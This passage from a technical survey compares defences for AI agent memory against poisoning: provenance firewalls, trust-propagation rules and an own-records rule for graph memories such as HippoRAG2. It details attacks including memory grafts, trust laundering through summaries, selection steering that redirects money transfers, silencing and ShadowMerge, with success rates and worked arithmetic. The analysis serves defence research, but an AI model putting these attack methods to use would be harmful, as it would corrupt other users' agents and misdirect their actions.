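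When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, 93% of 30 synthetic attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with the firewall. The firewall also allowed all 12 actions that the user had confirmed. Readable notes about sources were not enough without enforcement. When a smaller model included such notes in its memories, 97% of attacks succeeded, compared with 87% for its ordinary memories.

The protection depends on the labels. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they removed 20% of the provenance labels, no attack succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through. The firewall also checks only the actions an agent attempts, so it cannot stop the agent from skipping a validation step, as some MemoryGraft records recommend.

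Singh uses a minimum to decide how strongly each statement should change an agent's beliefs:

trust = min(provenance, content).

A memory's content score measures how confident its wording sounds, and its provenance, set by the channel it came through, caps that score. Singh's scoring program gave confidently worded falsehoods 0.96 on average and hedged ones 0.25, so without the cap an attacker could gain trust just by sounding sure. If the cap for the web is 0.2, a web memory with either score is trusted at 0.2.

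This cap is why fifty false statements could not overturn four trusted ones in Singh's simulation. When two values compete, a statement with trust *r* multiplies the odds of its value by *r*/(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.2 this factor is one quarter, so each repetition of a false value makes it less likely. Repetition has no effect at 0.5 and makes the false value more likely above that. At 0.55, fifty statements multiply the odds by more than 20,000, and Singh found that the protection fails above roughly this level of trust.

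The cap blocks true corrections by the same arithmetic. At a trust of 0.3, a correct statement counts as evidence that it is false. When Singh sent a reliable source through such a channel, accuracy fell to 21% in the scenarios with the most conflicting noise.

The cap did not stop false statements from a trusted tool because they received the tool's ceiling. When Singh used the ceiling of each statement's original source instead, none succeeded. But the simulation supplied those sources, and Singh did not build a system to track them.

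### Tracking influence through rewrites

Ouyang and Hou built a system that records which older entries the agent had retrieved when it created each new memory, and estimates how much each entry influenced the result on a scale from 0 to 1. An untrusted label passes from an older entry to the new one only if the estimated influence is above a threshold. If every step from an untrusted web page to a lesson the agent saved is above the threshold, the lesson inherits the label, and the agent cannot use it to justify a sensitive action such as a payment.

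Without a threshold, the label could spread through the whole store. Suppose 5% of records are untrusted, and each new record draws on four older ones picked at random. If one untrusted parent is enough to pass on the label, 19% of the new records inherit it. If the next generation draws only on those new records, 56% inherit it, and in the generation after that 96% do, which is too many for the label to help anyone choose between records.

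A threshold prevents this, but it can also lose the label in a long chain of derivations. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each further derivation, reaching 0.22 at the fifth. A threshold of 0.30 is safe for a single derivation but loses the label by the fifth. For chains of that length, they advise a threshold of 0.10 or less.

With this tracking, the system stopped all three simulated attacks, including the two that signatures had missed. The simulation used predetermined attacker behaviour and no language model, so it tested the rules but not the accuracy of the influence estimates. In practice, those estimates might come from a second language model, which can make errors about what influenced a text. Ouyang and Hou also ran six AgentDojo banking attacks with a real model in a deliberately vulnerable set-up. Their defence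 stopped all six attacks, which had all succeeded without a defence.

### Multiplying trust along the path

*MAP-Graph* scores each record by multiplying six factors, *S* × *I* × *F* × *P* × *V* × *A*, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

| Factor | How the system sets it |
|---|---|
| *S*, source trust | The lowest trust among the record's sources, or 0.80 if it has no recorded source |
| *I*, path integrity | 1, multiplied by 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted, 0.45 if any is private and 0.15 if any is revoked |
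| *F*, rewriting | 1, minus 0.10 for a summary, 0.08 for an agent's message and 0.03 for each later rewrite, but at least 0.35 |
| *P*, permission | 1 if the agent may read the record, otherwise 0 |
| *V*, verification | 1 plus 0.05 for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 1.20 |
| *A*, writer reliability | 0.95 by default |

The system ranks records by this score times their similarity to the request. Before an action, a gate checks the supporting records again. It blocks any high-risk action that relies on a record with an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor. It also requires at least one supporting record to score 0.30 or more for an answer, 0.60 for a low- or medium-risk action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. Even honest records score lower the further they are from the source. Before any bonus for trusted ancestors, a summary of a fully trusted document scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, just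 enough to support a high-risk action, but a lesson drawn from that summary scores only 0.83.

The test used 2,700 synthetic tasks in which four agents shared a memory. The system succeeded on 94.96% of them but made exactly the right decision on only 72.70%, because any safe response to an action that the system should not have allowed counted as a success, such as removing sensitive details when it should have blocked the action. Of its 737 inexact decisions, 601 were of that kind, 95 interfered with legitimate actions, and 41 allowed actions that it should have stopped.

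The benchmark supplied the trust labels, so these figures measure how well the rules work once someone has judged the sources. The system also cleared its memory after every task, whereas an experience store keeps records for months.

The gate provided most of the protection against poisoned memories. In the 450 tasks that contained them, the full system carried out no improper actions. Ranking records by trust made little difference on its own, since the system without the gate carried out improper actions in 34.9% of tasks, about the same as agents with no lasting memory (33.6%).

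### One chain under three rules

Suppose the web page about data checks has a trust of 0.2, and the agent follows the lesson in a later task. The record of that task is three derivations from the page. The table shows each record's trust as a percentage of the page's. In the last column, the final record also has ten weak endorsements, each from another outside source with a tenth of the page's trust.

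| Rule | Summary | Lesson | Later task | Later task with ten weak endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| *MAP-Graph*'s product | 21% | 21% | 20% | 2% |
| EigenTrust's sum, *a* = 0.15 | 85% | 72% | 61% | 146% |

Under the product rule, the final record scores 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.84 × 0.95 = 0.04, where 0.84 reflects one summary and two later rewrites. Under EigenTrust, each link passes on 85% of the trust. If all the trust from the ten weak sources goes to the final record, each source adds 8.5% of the page's trust, and together they raise the record's trust above that of the page it came from.

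Weak endorsements cannot raise a minimum or a product. Highly trusted ancestors can raise *MAP-Graph*'s score a little, from 20% to at most 24% in this chain. Under both rules, however, a single poor source lowers the score of a sound record. An attacker could exploit this by getting a disreputable page into the prompt while the agent is writing a useful record.

The treatment of missing sources matters even more. If the agent lost all information about the web page, *MAP-Graph*'s default would raise the final record's trust from 0.04 to 0.64, enough to support a medium-risk action. Xu and colleagues give such records their lowest label, which blocks some legitimate actions but leaves an attacker no reason to erase the source.

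### What origin-bound authority proves

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise a memory's authority by transforming it, without approval from a trusted party. The attacker might have the agent summarise the memory, have a trusted tool repeat it, or plant several copies that seem to agree. In Louck's system, authority depends only on the origin recorded when content arrives. Anything derived from untrusted input stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received such input.

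Louck checked this with a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of a memory system. Defences that rely on a memory's text, or on a link that rewriting can erase, allowed an untrusted memory to authorise an action. So did a system that did not record where each memory came from when it arrived. Louck's rule prevented this in all 3,270 states that the model could reach, with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck extends the result to larger systems with an argument that is partly machine-checked and partly done by hand.

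The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the attacker controls neither the user's approvals nor two independent trusted parties. When the attacker did control two independent parties, 67% of attacks succeeded. When the two parties belonged to the same organisation or relied on the same data, the system counted them as one and stopped every attack. Requiring three parties also stopped an attacker who controlled two.

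In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 47% of the time against link tracking, and never against Louck's system. The 47% is weaker evidence against Ouyang and Hou's design than it appears, because Louck assumed that summarising a memory erases its link, and their system is built to record that link. Louck's version of link tracking also trusted any memory whose link was missing. When it treated those memories as untrusted instead, attacks that relied on summaries no longer succeeded, but attacks that used a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, and the defence blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

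Louck also ran a version of MemoryGraft, which succeeded 41% of the time without a defence and never against origin-bound authority. That test counted only consequential actions, such as making payments, changing settings or sending data. Louck's guarantee does not cover misleading answers or attacks that change which trusted records a search selects.

### When the useful evidence comes from outside

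An agent that answers questions from memory, or copies a method from it, needs protection before it acts. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) therefore tested provenance at retrieval, in a memory system Karunanidhi had helped to build. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hidden in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi added three ordinary-sounding exchanges that stated a false answer. These exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory and cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test let through all 360 false exchanges, because their only flaw was that they were false.

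The system ranks records by a weighted sum, normally with weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust. Trusted chat records had a trust value of 0.7 and the false exchanges had 0, so the false ones scored 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 lower on trust. They needed 0.105/0.60 = 0.175 more similarity to make up the difference, and had 0.32 more than the genuine evidence because they were worded like the questions. Accuracy with this ranking was 31.7%, not significantly better than with no defence.

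Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight on similarity to 0.45. The false exchanges would now have needed an advantage of 0.54 in similarity, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. However, the new weights worked by excluding all untrusted content. In a test with no false exchanges, where the true answers arrived through the untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the search returned none of the evidence. Few systems would receive all their evidence through that channel. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so an agent that gets a tenth of its evidence that way would lose about a tenth of its answers.

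Multiplying similarity by trust has much the same effect. With the scores in the chain above, a record of the later task that matched a request perfectly would rank below any summary that came from a fully trusted document and had a similarity above 0.05. A large store will nearly always contain such summaries. A coding agent learns much of what it knows from other people's documentation, so a strict rule would hold back the useful lessons in its experience store along with the grafts.

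Checking authority only when the agent acts keeps those lessons available, but it would not have stopped the false answers in Karunanidhi's test, since answering a question is not a restricted action. Karunanidhi suggests a quota on untrusted records in the prompt instead, but has not tested it. The undefended searches returned 15 records for each question, three of them false, so a quota of three would have removed none of the false records. A quota of one would have left the false record that ranked first. If the true evidence had also come from outside, that false record would have filled the quota and excluded the true evidence.

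## Random-walk ranking over a shared memory graph

Some agent memories rank records with nearly the same equation as EigenTrust. They store records in a graph and select which ones the agent reads using a random walk that keeps restarting at nodes related to the user's question. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) attacks such memories and compares several defences. One defence restarts the walk at trusted nodes instead, as EigenTrust does, so the paper is the closest published test of EigenTrust's mathematics on agent memory.

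### How HippoRAG2 ranks records

*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) introduces HippoRAG2, which uses a language model to extract short facts, such as (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello), from each stored passage. Each passage and each name or phrase in these facts becomes a node in the graph. Links connect passages to the phrases they contain, and connect phrases that are related or similar in meaning.

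The links help with questions that no single passage answers, such as "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" One passage gives Hort's birthplace as Montebello, and another places Montebello in Rockland County. An embedding search ranked the passage about Hort first, followed by passages about Horton Park and Hertfordshire. HippoRAG2 matched the question to facts about Hort, restarted its walk mainly at "Montebello", "Erik Hort" and "New York", and ranked the Montebello passage third. Across five sets of questions, HippoRAG2's first five results contained 78.2% of the passages needed, compared with 73.4% for the best embedding search.

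The method is personalised PageRank, which the system's first version, *HippoRAG* (2024), also used. In the notation used for EigenTrust, the final scores satisfy

π = (1 − *a*) *P*ᵀπ + *a* *r*,

where π is the list of scores, *P* holds the share of the walk that each node passes along each of its links, and *r* sets where the walk restarts. HippoRAG2 uses a restart weight of 0.5. Replacing *P* with the table of ratings *C*, and *r* with the pre-trusted peers *p*, gives EigenTrust.

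Unlike EigenTrust's scores, HippoRAG2's scores measure how closely a record is connected to the question, not how honest it is. A link in EigenTrust is one peer's judgment of another, while a link in HippoRAG2 may mean only that a passage mentions a name. EigenTrust always restarts its walk at the same few pre-trusted peers, but HippoRAG2 chooses new restart points for every question. These are up to five matching phrases and all the passages, with each passage given a small weight that depends on how well its text matches the question. A passage that put Montebello in the wrong county could therefore score as highly as the correct one.

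### Steering what another party's agent reads

Many graph memories have several writers, such as the two speakers in a long conversation or a group of agents that pool their results. Fei and colleagues describe an attack they call selection steering, in which one writer adds links that make another party's agent read a different selection of that party's own genuine records. The attacker doesn't have to forge or delete any records, and the attacker's own records don't need to appear in the results.

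In one example, an agent must send money to whichever of two authors was born first. A compromised agent that shares its memory adds six links to the graph. These lift an unrelated but genuine passage to the top of the search results, and the first agent pays the wrong author. Origin checks such as Louck's and *MAP-Graph*'s examine the records behind an action, which are all genuine here. They don't examine the links that caused those records to be selected, and the agent never sees those links.

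HippoRAG2 accepts only text from its users, so Fei and colleagues inserted links directly into its graph for most of their measurements. They also tested an attacker who could write only text and who added one short passage for each of a question's starting phrases. HippoRAG2 then turned these passages into links. For 36.5% of 200 questions, this changed which records HippoRAG2 selected, and none of the attacker's passages was among them. Similar passages about unrelated subjects did not change the selection.

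### When a few links are enough

A new link diverts part of the walk from the node it is attached to. If a node has three links of equal weight and the attacker adds a fourth, a quarter of the walk leaving that node now goes where the attacker chose. The score that a target record gains is approximately

(1 − *a*) Σₛ πₛ *W* / (*W* + *d*ₛ).

The sum covers the nodes from which the attacker links to the target. πₛ is the score of node *s* before the attack, *d*ₛ is the total weight of its existing links, and *W* is the weight of each new link. Fei and colleagues' flip condition predicts that the target will enter the selection if this added score exceeds the score gap between the target and the lowest-ranked selected record.

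In one worked example, a question led to five starting phrases. Four had scores of about 0.001 and links with a total weight of 3 each. The fifth was a hub with a score of 0.012 and a total link weight of 20. The attacker linked all five to a wrong record, using links of weight 1. Each of the four smaller phrases diverted 0.001/4 = 0.00025 and the hub diverted 0.012/21 = 0.00057, for a total of 0.00157. Multiplying by 1 − *a* = 0.5 gives an added score of 0.00079. This was slightly more than the gap of 0.00076, so the condition predicted that the wrong record would just get in. It took fifth place out of five, and the correct record stayed first.

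Heavier links would have added more, but at most 0.008, which is half the combined score of the five starting nodes. Even light links are often enough to change the selection, because most starting nodes have few other links. On four test graphs, six links of weight 1 or less changed it for 32% to 50% of the questions that HippoRAG2 answered through its graph.

To test the condition, Fei and colleagues built a fifth graph and recorded their predictions for 732 questions before attacking it. The predictions had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.99, which means that a randomly chosen question whose selection changed had about a 99% chance of having a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen question whose selection did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The predictions underestimated the share of questions whose selection changed by up to 5.3 percentage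 points, mainly because the formula ignores the part of the walk that leaves the target and returns along the new links.

The calculation uses only the graph from before the attack, so an operator can predict which questions are exposed. It is less accurate when the attacker links to a phrase shared by many records instead of to one record. In that case, a fuller version that also counts the score other records lose gave an AUC of about 0.87 to 0.90.

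### From a changed selection to a wrong answer

Most changed selections did no harm, often because the correct record was still among those selected. The text-only attacker caused 8 of 140 correct answers to become wrong. When the agent's task was to send money, inserted links caused it to misdirect 22 of 499 transfers it would otherwise have made correctly. In the shared-memory test with the two authors, the links caused 14 of 132 such transfers to be misdirected.

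Simple counting was much easier to exploit than a random walk. Graphiti, another graph memory, can rank facts by how often its sources mention them. Fei and colleagues had an attacker resubmit a few of the victim's own facts, typically five. Graphiti counted each resubmission as another mention, which pushed other facts out of the top ten. The test was limited to questions where ten resubmissions would be enough. The agent had answered 66 of these correctly before the attack, and it got 70% of them wrong afterward, although it read nothing new. With ordinary, harmless additions instead, it got 2% wrong.

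Five of the ten selection methods that Fei and colleagues examined could be steered through links between records. The others ranked records by their text or gave links too little influence to overturn the ranking. MemoryGraft's target, DataInterpreter, searches only by words and embeddings, so it has no links to exploit. Adding a trust graph to such a store would give an attacker links to manipulate.

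### Restarting at trusted nodes

Fei and colleagues compared defences on LoCoMo, a set of long two-person conversations. Each speaker was the victim once, with the other as the attacker, which gave 694 questions. Answering more than half of them required something the other speaker had said. HippoRAG2 selected five conversation turns per question, and recall is the average share of the needed turns that were among those five.

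The table's two attack columns give the share of questions for which at least one needed turn was selected. Without an attack, that share was 59%. One attack linked the question's phrases to a wrong turn, and the other linked them to a phrase connected with the right answer. The results for the TrustRank-style restart and the ideal case in the last row come from a second run on 665 of the questions, where the results without a defence were almost the same as in the first run.

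| Defence | Recall without an attack | Links to a wrong turn | Links to the answer's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 50% | 47% |
| Refuse everything the other party writes | 0.215 | 32% | 32% |
| Keep the other party's records but none of its links | 0.331 | 48% | 48% |
| Provenance gate, radius 1 | 0.210 | 54% | 47% |
| Provenance gate, radius 2 | 0.001 | 17% | 1% |
| TrustRank-style restart | 0.212 | 27% | 25% |
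| Own-records rule | 0.396 | 59% | 59% |
| Delete exactly the attacker's links | 0.395 | 59% | 59% |

TrustRank applies nearly the same equation as EigenTrust to web pages, and Garcia-Molina worked on both. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed that experts check a small set of pages and that the random walk restart only at the ones they judge to be good. To imitate TrustRank in HippoRAG2, Fei and colleagues moved half of the restarts to nodes the victim had written.

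Restarting the walk at the victim's nodes cut recall from 0.395 to 0.212 even without an attack. This was probably because the restarts did not depend on the question and because they favoured the victim's own turns, while many questions needed the other speaker's. The restarts also left the attacker's links in place. Under all six attacks in the comparison, this method selected a needed turn less often than HippoRAG2 did with no defence.

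The result shows that moving the restarts to trusted nodes makes a relevance search worse at finding relevant records, and that trusted restarts cannot undo links an attacker has attached to the trusted nodes. It provides little evidence about a trust score calculated separately and then combined with relevance, because the links in this test were not ratings and the trusted nodes were the victim's own, with no outside check.

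After the search, the provenance gate flags untrusted links, drops any selected record near one, and replaces it with one from further down the ranking. At radius 1, the gate drops only records that a flagged link touches. At radius 2, it also drops records that share a phrase with a flagged link.

With a radius of 2, the gate did worse than no defence. The attacker's links began at the phrases in the victim's question, and the gate also dropped the correct records because they were close to those phrases. Where the attacker attached the links therefore determined which genuine records the gate removed. The attack alone lowered the accuracy of the agent's answers by 2.4 percentage points, and adding the gate increased the loss to 17.7 points.

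Comparing the selected records with one another didn't help either. Fei and colleagues ran A-MemGuard, which discards records that disagree with the rest, on 42 wrong answers from another Graphiti attack, in which a single contradictory remark had caused the memory to mark one of the victim's true facts as expired. A-MemGuard corrected none of them. On the same questions without the attack, it spoiled nine correct answers by discarding the right fact as an outlier.

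### Who can attach a link to whose node

On the web, normally only a page's author can add links from it. Similarly, each peer in EigenTrust divides only its own trust. In a shared memory graph, however, any writer can add links from someone else's node. In HippoRAG2, a writer can link a passage to the "Montebello" node just by mentioning Montebello in it, and the node then passes part of its walk to that passage.

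In the four-peer network, suppose peer 4, a colluder, could edit the ratings of pre-trusted peer 1 and give itself half of peer 1's trust. At *a* = 0.15, the colluders' total trust would rise from 0.394 to 0.707. The limit on colluders' trust would still hold, but the colluders could now set the amount of honest trust it depends on.

TrustRank assumes that good web pages seldom link to bad ones, but Gyöngyi and colleagues knew that spammers can post links on a good site's unmoderated message board. In a shared memory graph, outsiders can likewise add links to any name that several parties can mention.

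Measuring trust instead of relevance would not solve this on its own. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a method that spreads human ratings of a few documents across a large collection. If two documents support each other, the method pulls their trust scores together. If they contradict each other, it pushes the scores towards a total of 1, so a document that contradicts a highly trusted one loses trust. EigenTrust cannot pass distrust along in this way.

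Li and Chen infer many of these links from the documents' text. An attacker could therefore repeat a trusted document's claims, gain a supporting link to it, and add one false statement. Li and Chen report better retrieval and more accurate answers on three sets of questions. For two of these sets, however, they simulated the documents' sources by grouping true and false documents separately and linking documents within each group. One bad rating could then lower the trust of a whole group of false documents, which would be harder if true and false documents shared a source.

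### Counting links only at their writer's own records

Fei and colleagues' own-records rule restores the restriction that holds on the web. When the memory searches on behalf of one party, a link from any other writer counts only if it touches one of that writer's own records. The six links in the money-transfer example touched none of the attacker's records, so the search ignores them. If an honest speaker says something about Montebello, the links from that turn still count, and the other party's agent can find what was said.

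The rule must also limit where the walk restarts. HippoRAG2 restarts partly at passages whose text matches the question, so an attacker can write a matching passage that passes its score to neighbouring records. Under the rule, any score that another party's passage gets for matching the question stays with that passage. Adding passages that repeat a name from the question also cannot reduce that name's restart weight.

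Both restrictions were necessary. Fei and colleagues tested a text-only attacker who wrote 20 passages for each starting phrase. With no defence, the attacker changed the selection for 26.5% of questions without any of its own passages appearing in it. Filtering links alone raised this to 62.0%. Keeping text-match scores on their own passages lowered it to 24.5%, and protecting the restart weights as well lowered it to 8.0%.

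On LoCoMo, the full rule kept recall at 0.396, essentially the same as with no defence. Under all six attacks, it selected a needed turn for 59% of questions, almost exactly as often as if the attacker's links had been deleted. It also prevented every misdirected transfer. A version of the rule for counting mentions corrected all but one of the Graphiti answers that resubmitted facts had spoiled.

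The rule can lower recall more when agents need another party's links between two phrases. In one test, the other party had written the first passage needed for every multi-step question, and the rule lowered recall by up to 3.2 percentage points. The rule also added about 0.04 to 0.05 seconds to each search.

Fei and colleagues also proved a limit on what an attacker can change by adding links under the rule. Let *A* be the attacker's records that the new links touch, and let ω(*A*) and ω′(*A*) be the amounts of the walk that reach those records from elsewhere, before and after the attack. Adding up the changes to the scores of everyone else's records gives a total of at most

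(2/*a*) (ω(*A*) + ω′(*A*)).

At HippoRAG2's restart weight of 0.5, the multiplier is 4. If the attacker's records receive none of the walk, the attacker cannot change anyone else's score. If they receive 1% of it both before and after, the changes add up to at most 0.08. As with the limit on colluders' trust, a lower restart weight makes the bound looser. They also proved that a filter that judges each link by its writer and the ownership of its endpoints cannot keep any more links and still guarantee such a limit.

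The bound doesn't rule out changes when two records have nearly equal scores. If the gap between the fifth and sixth records were 0.00076, as small as the gap in the worked case, the bound would allow a change once ω(*A*) and ω′(*A*) added up to 0.00019. In close cases, the evidence for protection therefore comes more from the experiments than from the guarantee.

### What an attacker can still do

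An attacker who knows the rule can still attach many of their own records to the names in a question. The walk then goes back and forth between those names and the attacker's records, so it reaches the records the victim needs less often. Fei and colleagues call this silencing.

They calculated that silencing could push the correct record out of the results for at most 9.7% of the LoCoMo questions. Reaching that limit took thousands of new records, more than the conversation itself contained. In about three-quarters of those cases, the results also included one of the attacker's earlier turns, which a check on records could detect. For up to 9.5% of questions, an attacker who instead chose the best names for each question pushed the correct record out without any of their own records appearing in the results. This took no more than 1,024 new records.

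The rule also leaves false records in the store. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack of the same name that uses an ordinary message to plant a false relation beside a true one. For example, if the memory holds evidence that nitric oxide is crucial to a drug's effects, the attacker might add a relation in which it is not crucial. Both relations concern the same substance and the same kind of claim, so a later search returns them together.

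Luo and colleagues tested ShadowMerge on Mem0's graph memory, using medical questions, shopping tasks and office tools. On average, the agent gave the answer or took the action the attacker chose 93.8% of the time. Rewording messages before saving them didn't change the average success rate, because the rewording usually kept the false claim. The memories were small, with 20 background messages in the main tests and up to 40 in others, so the true relation had little support. Luo and colleagues suggest recording who wrote each relation and checking whether that writer has authority over the subject, but they tested neither idea. Unlike selection steering, ShadowMerge shows the agent false content, which a reliable origin check could at least trace.

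The own-records rule also requires knowing who wrote each link. An attacker with many identities gets a separate allowance for each one, so Fei and colleagues suggest combining the rule with a defence against Sybil attacks. An attacker who can edit the database directly could change the writers' names. In *Hop-Decayed Influence*, Park, Le and Cooper (2026) assumed that kind of access to HippoRAG2. They altered 49 of its 311,419 precomputed scores and other ranking aids (about 0.016%) and reported a 94% success rate at turning correct answers wrong.

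Fei and colleagues let a party treat a trusted agent, such as one that organises the shared memory, as if it were the party itself. If an attacker fools that agent, the links the agent writes count in full.

The rule has no effect in a store with one writer, because it filters only other parties' links. An agent that writes its own experience store is the only writer, even when the content came from a stranger's README. Fei and colleagues assign a link extracted from text to whoever wrote the text, so a store could treat the README's author as a separate writer and ignore that author's links when they touch none of the author's own records. This would require tracking which records came from the README, even after the agent had summarised and reused them.
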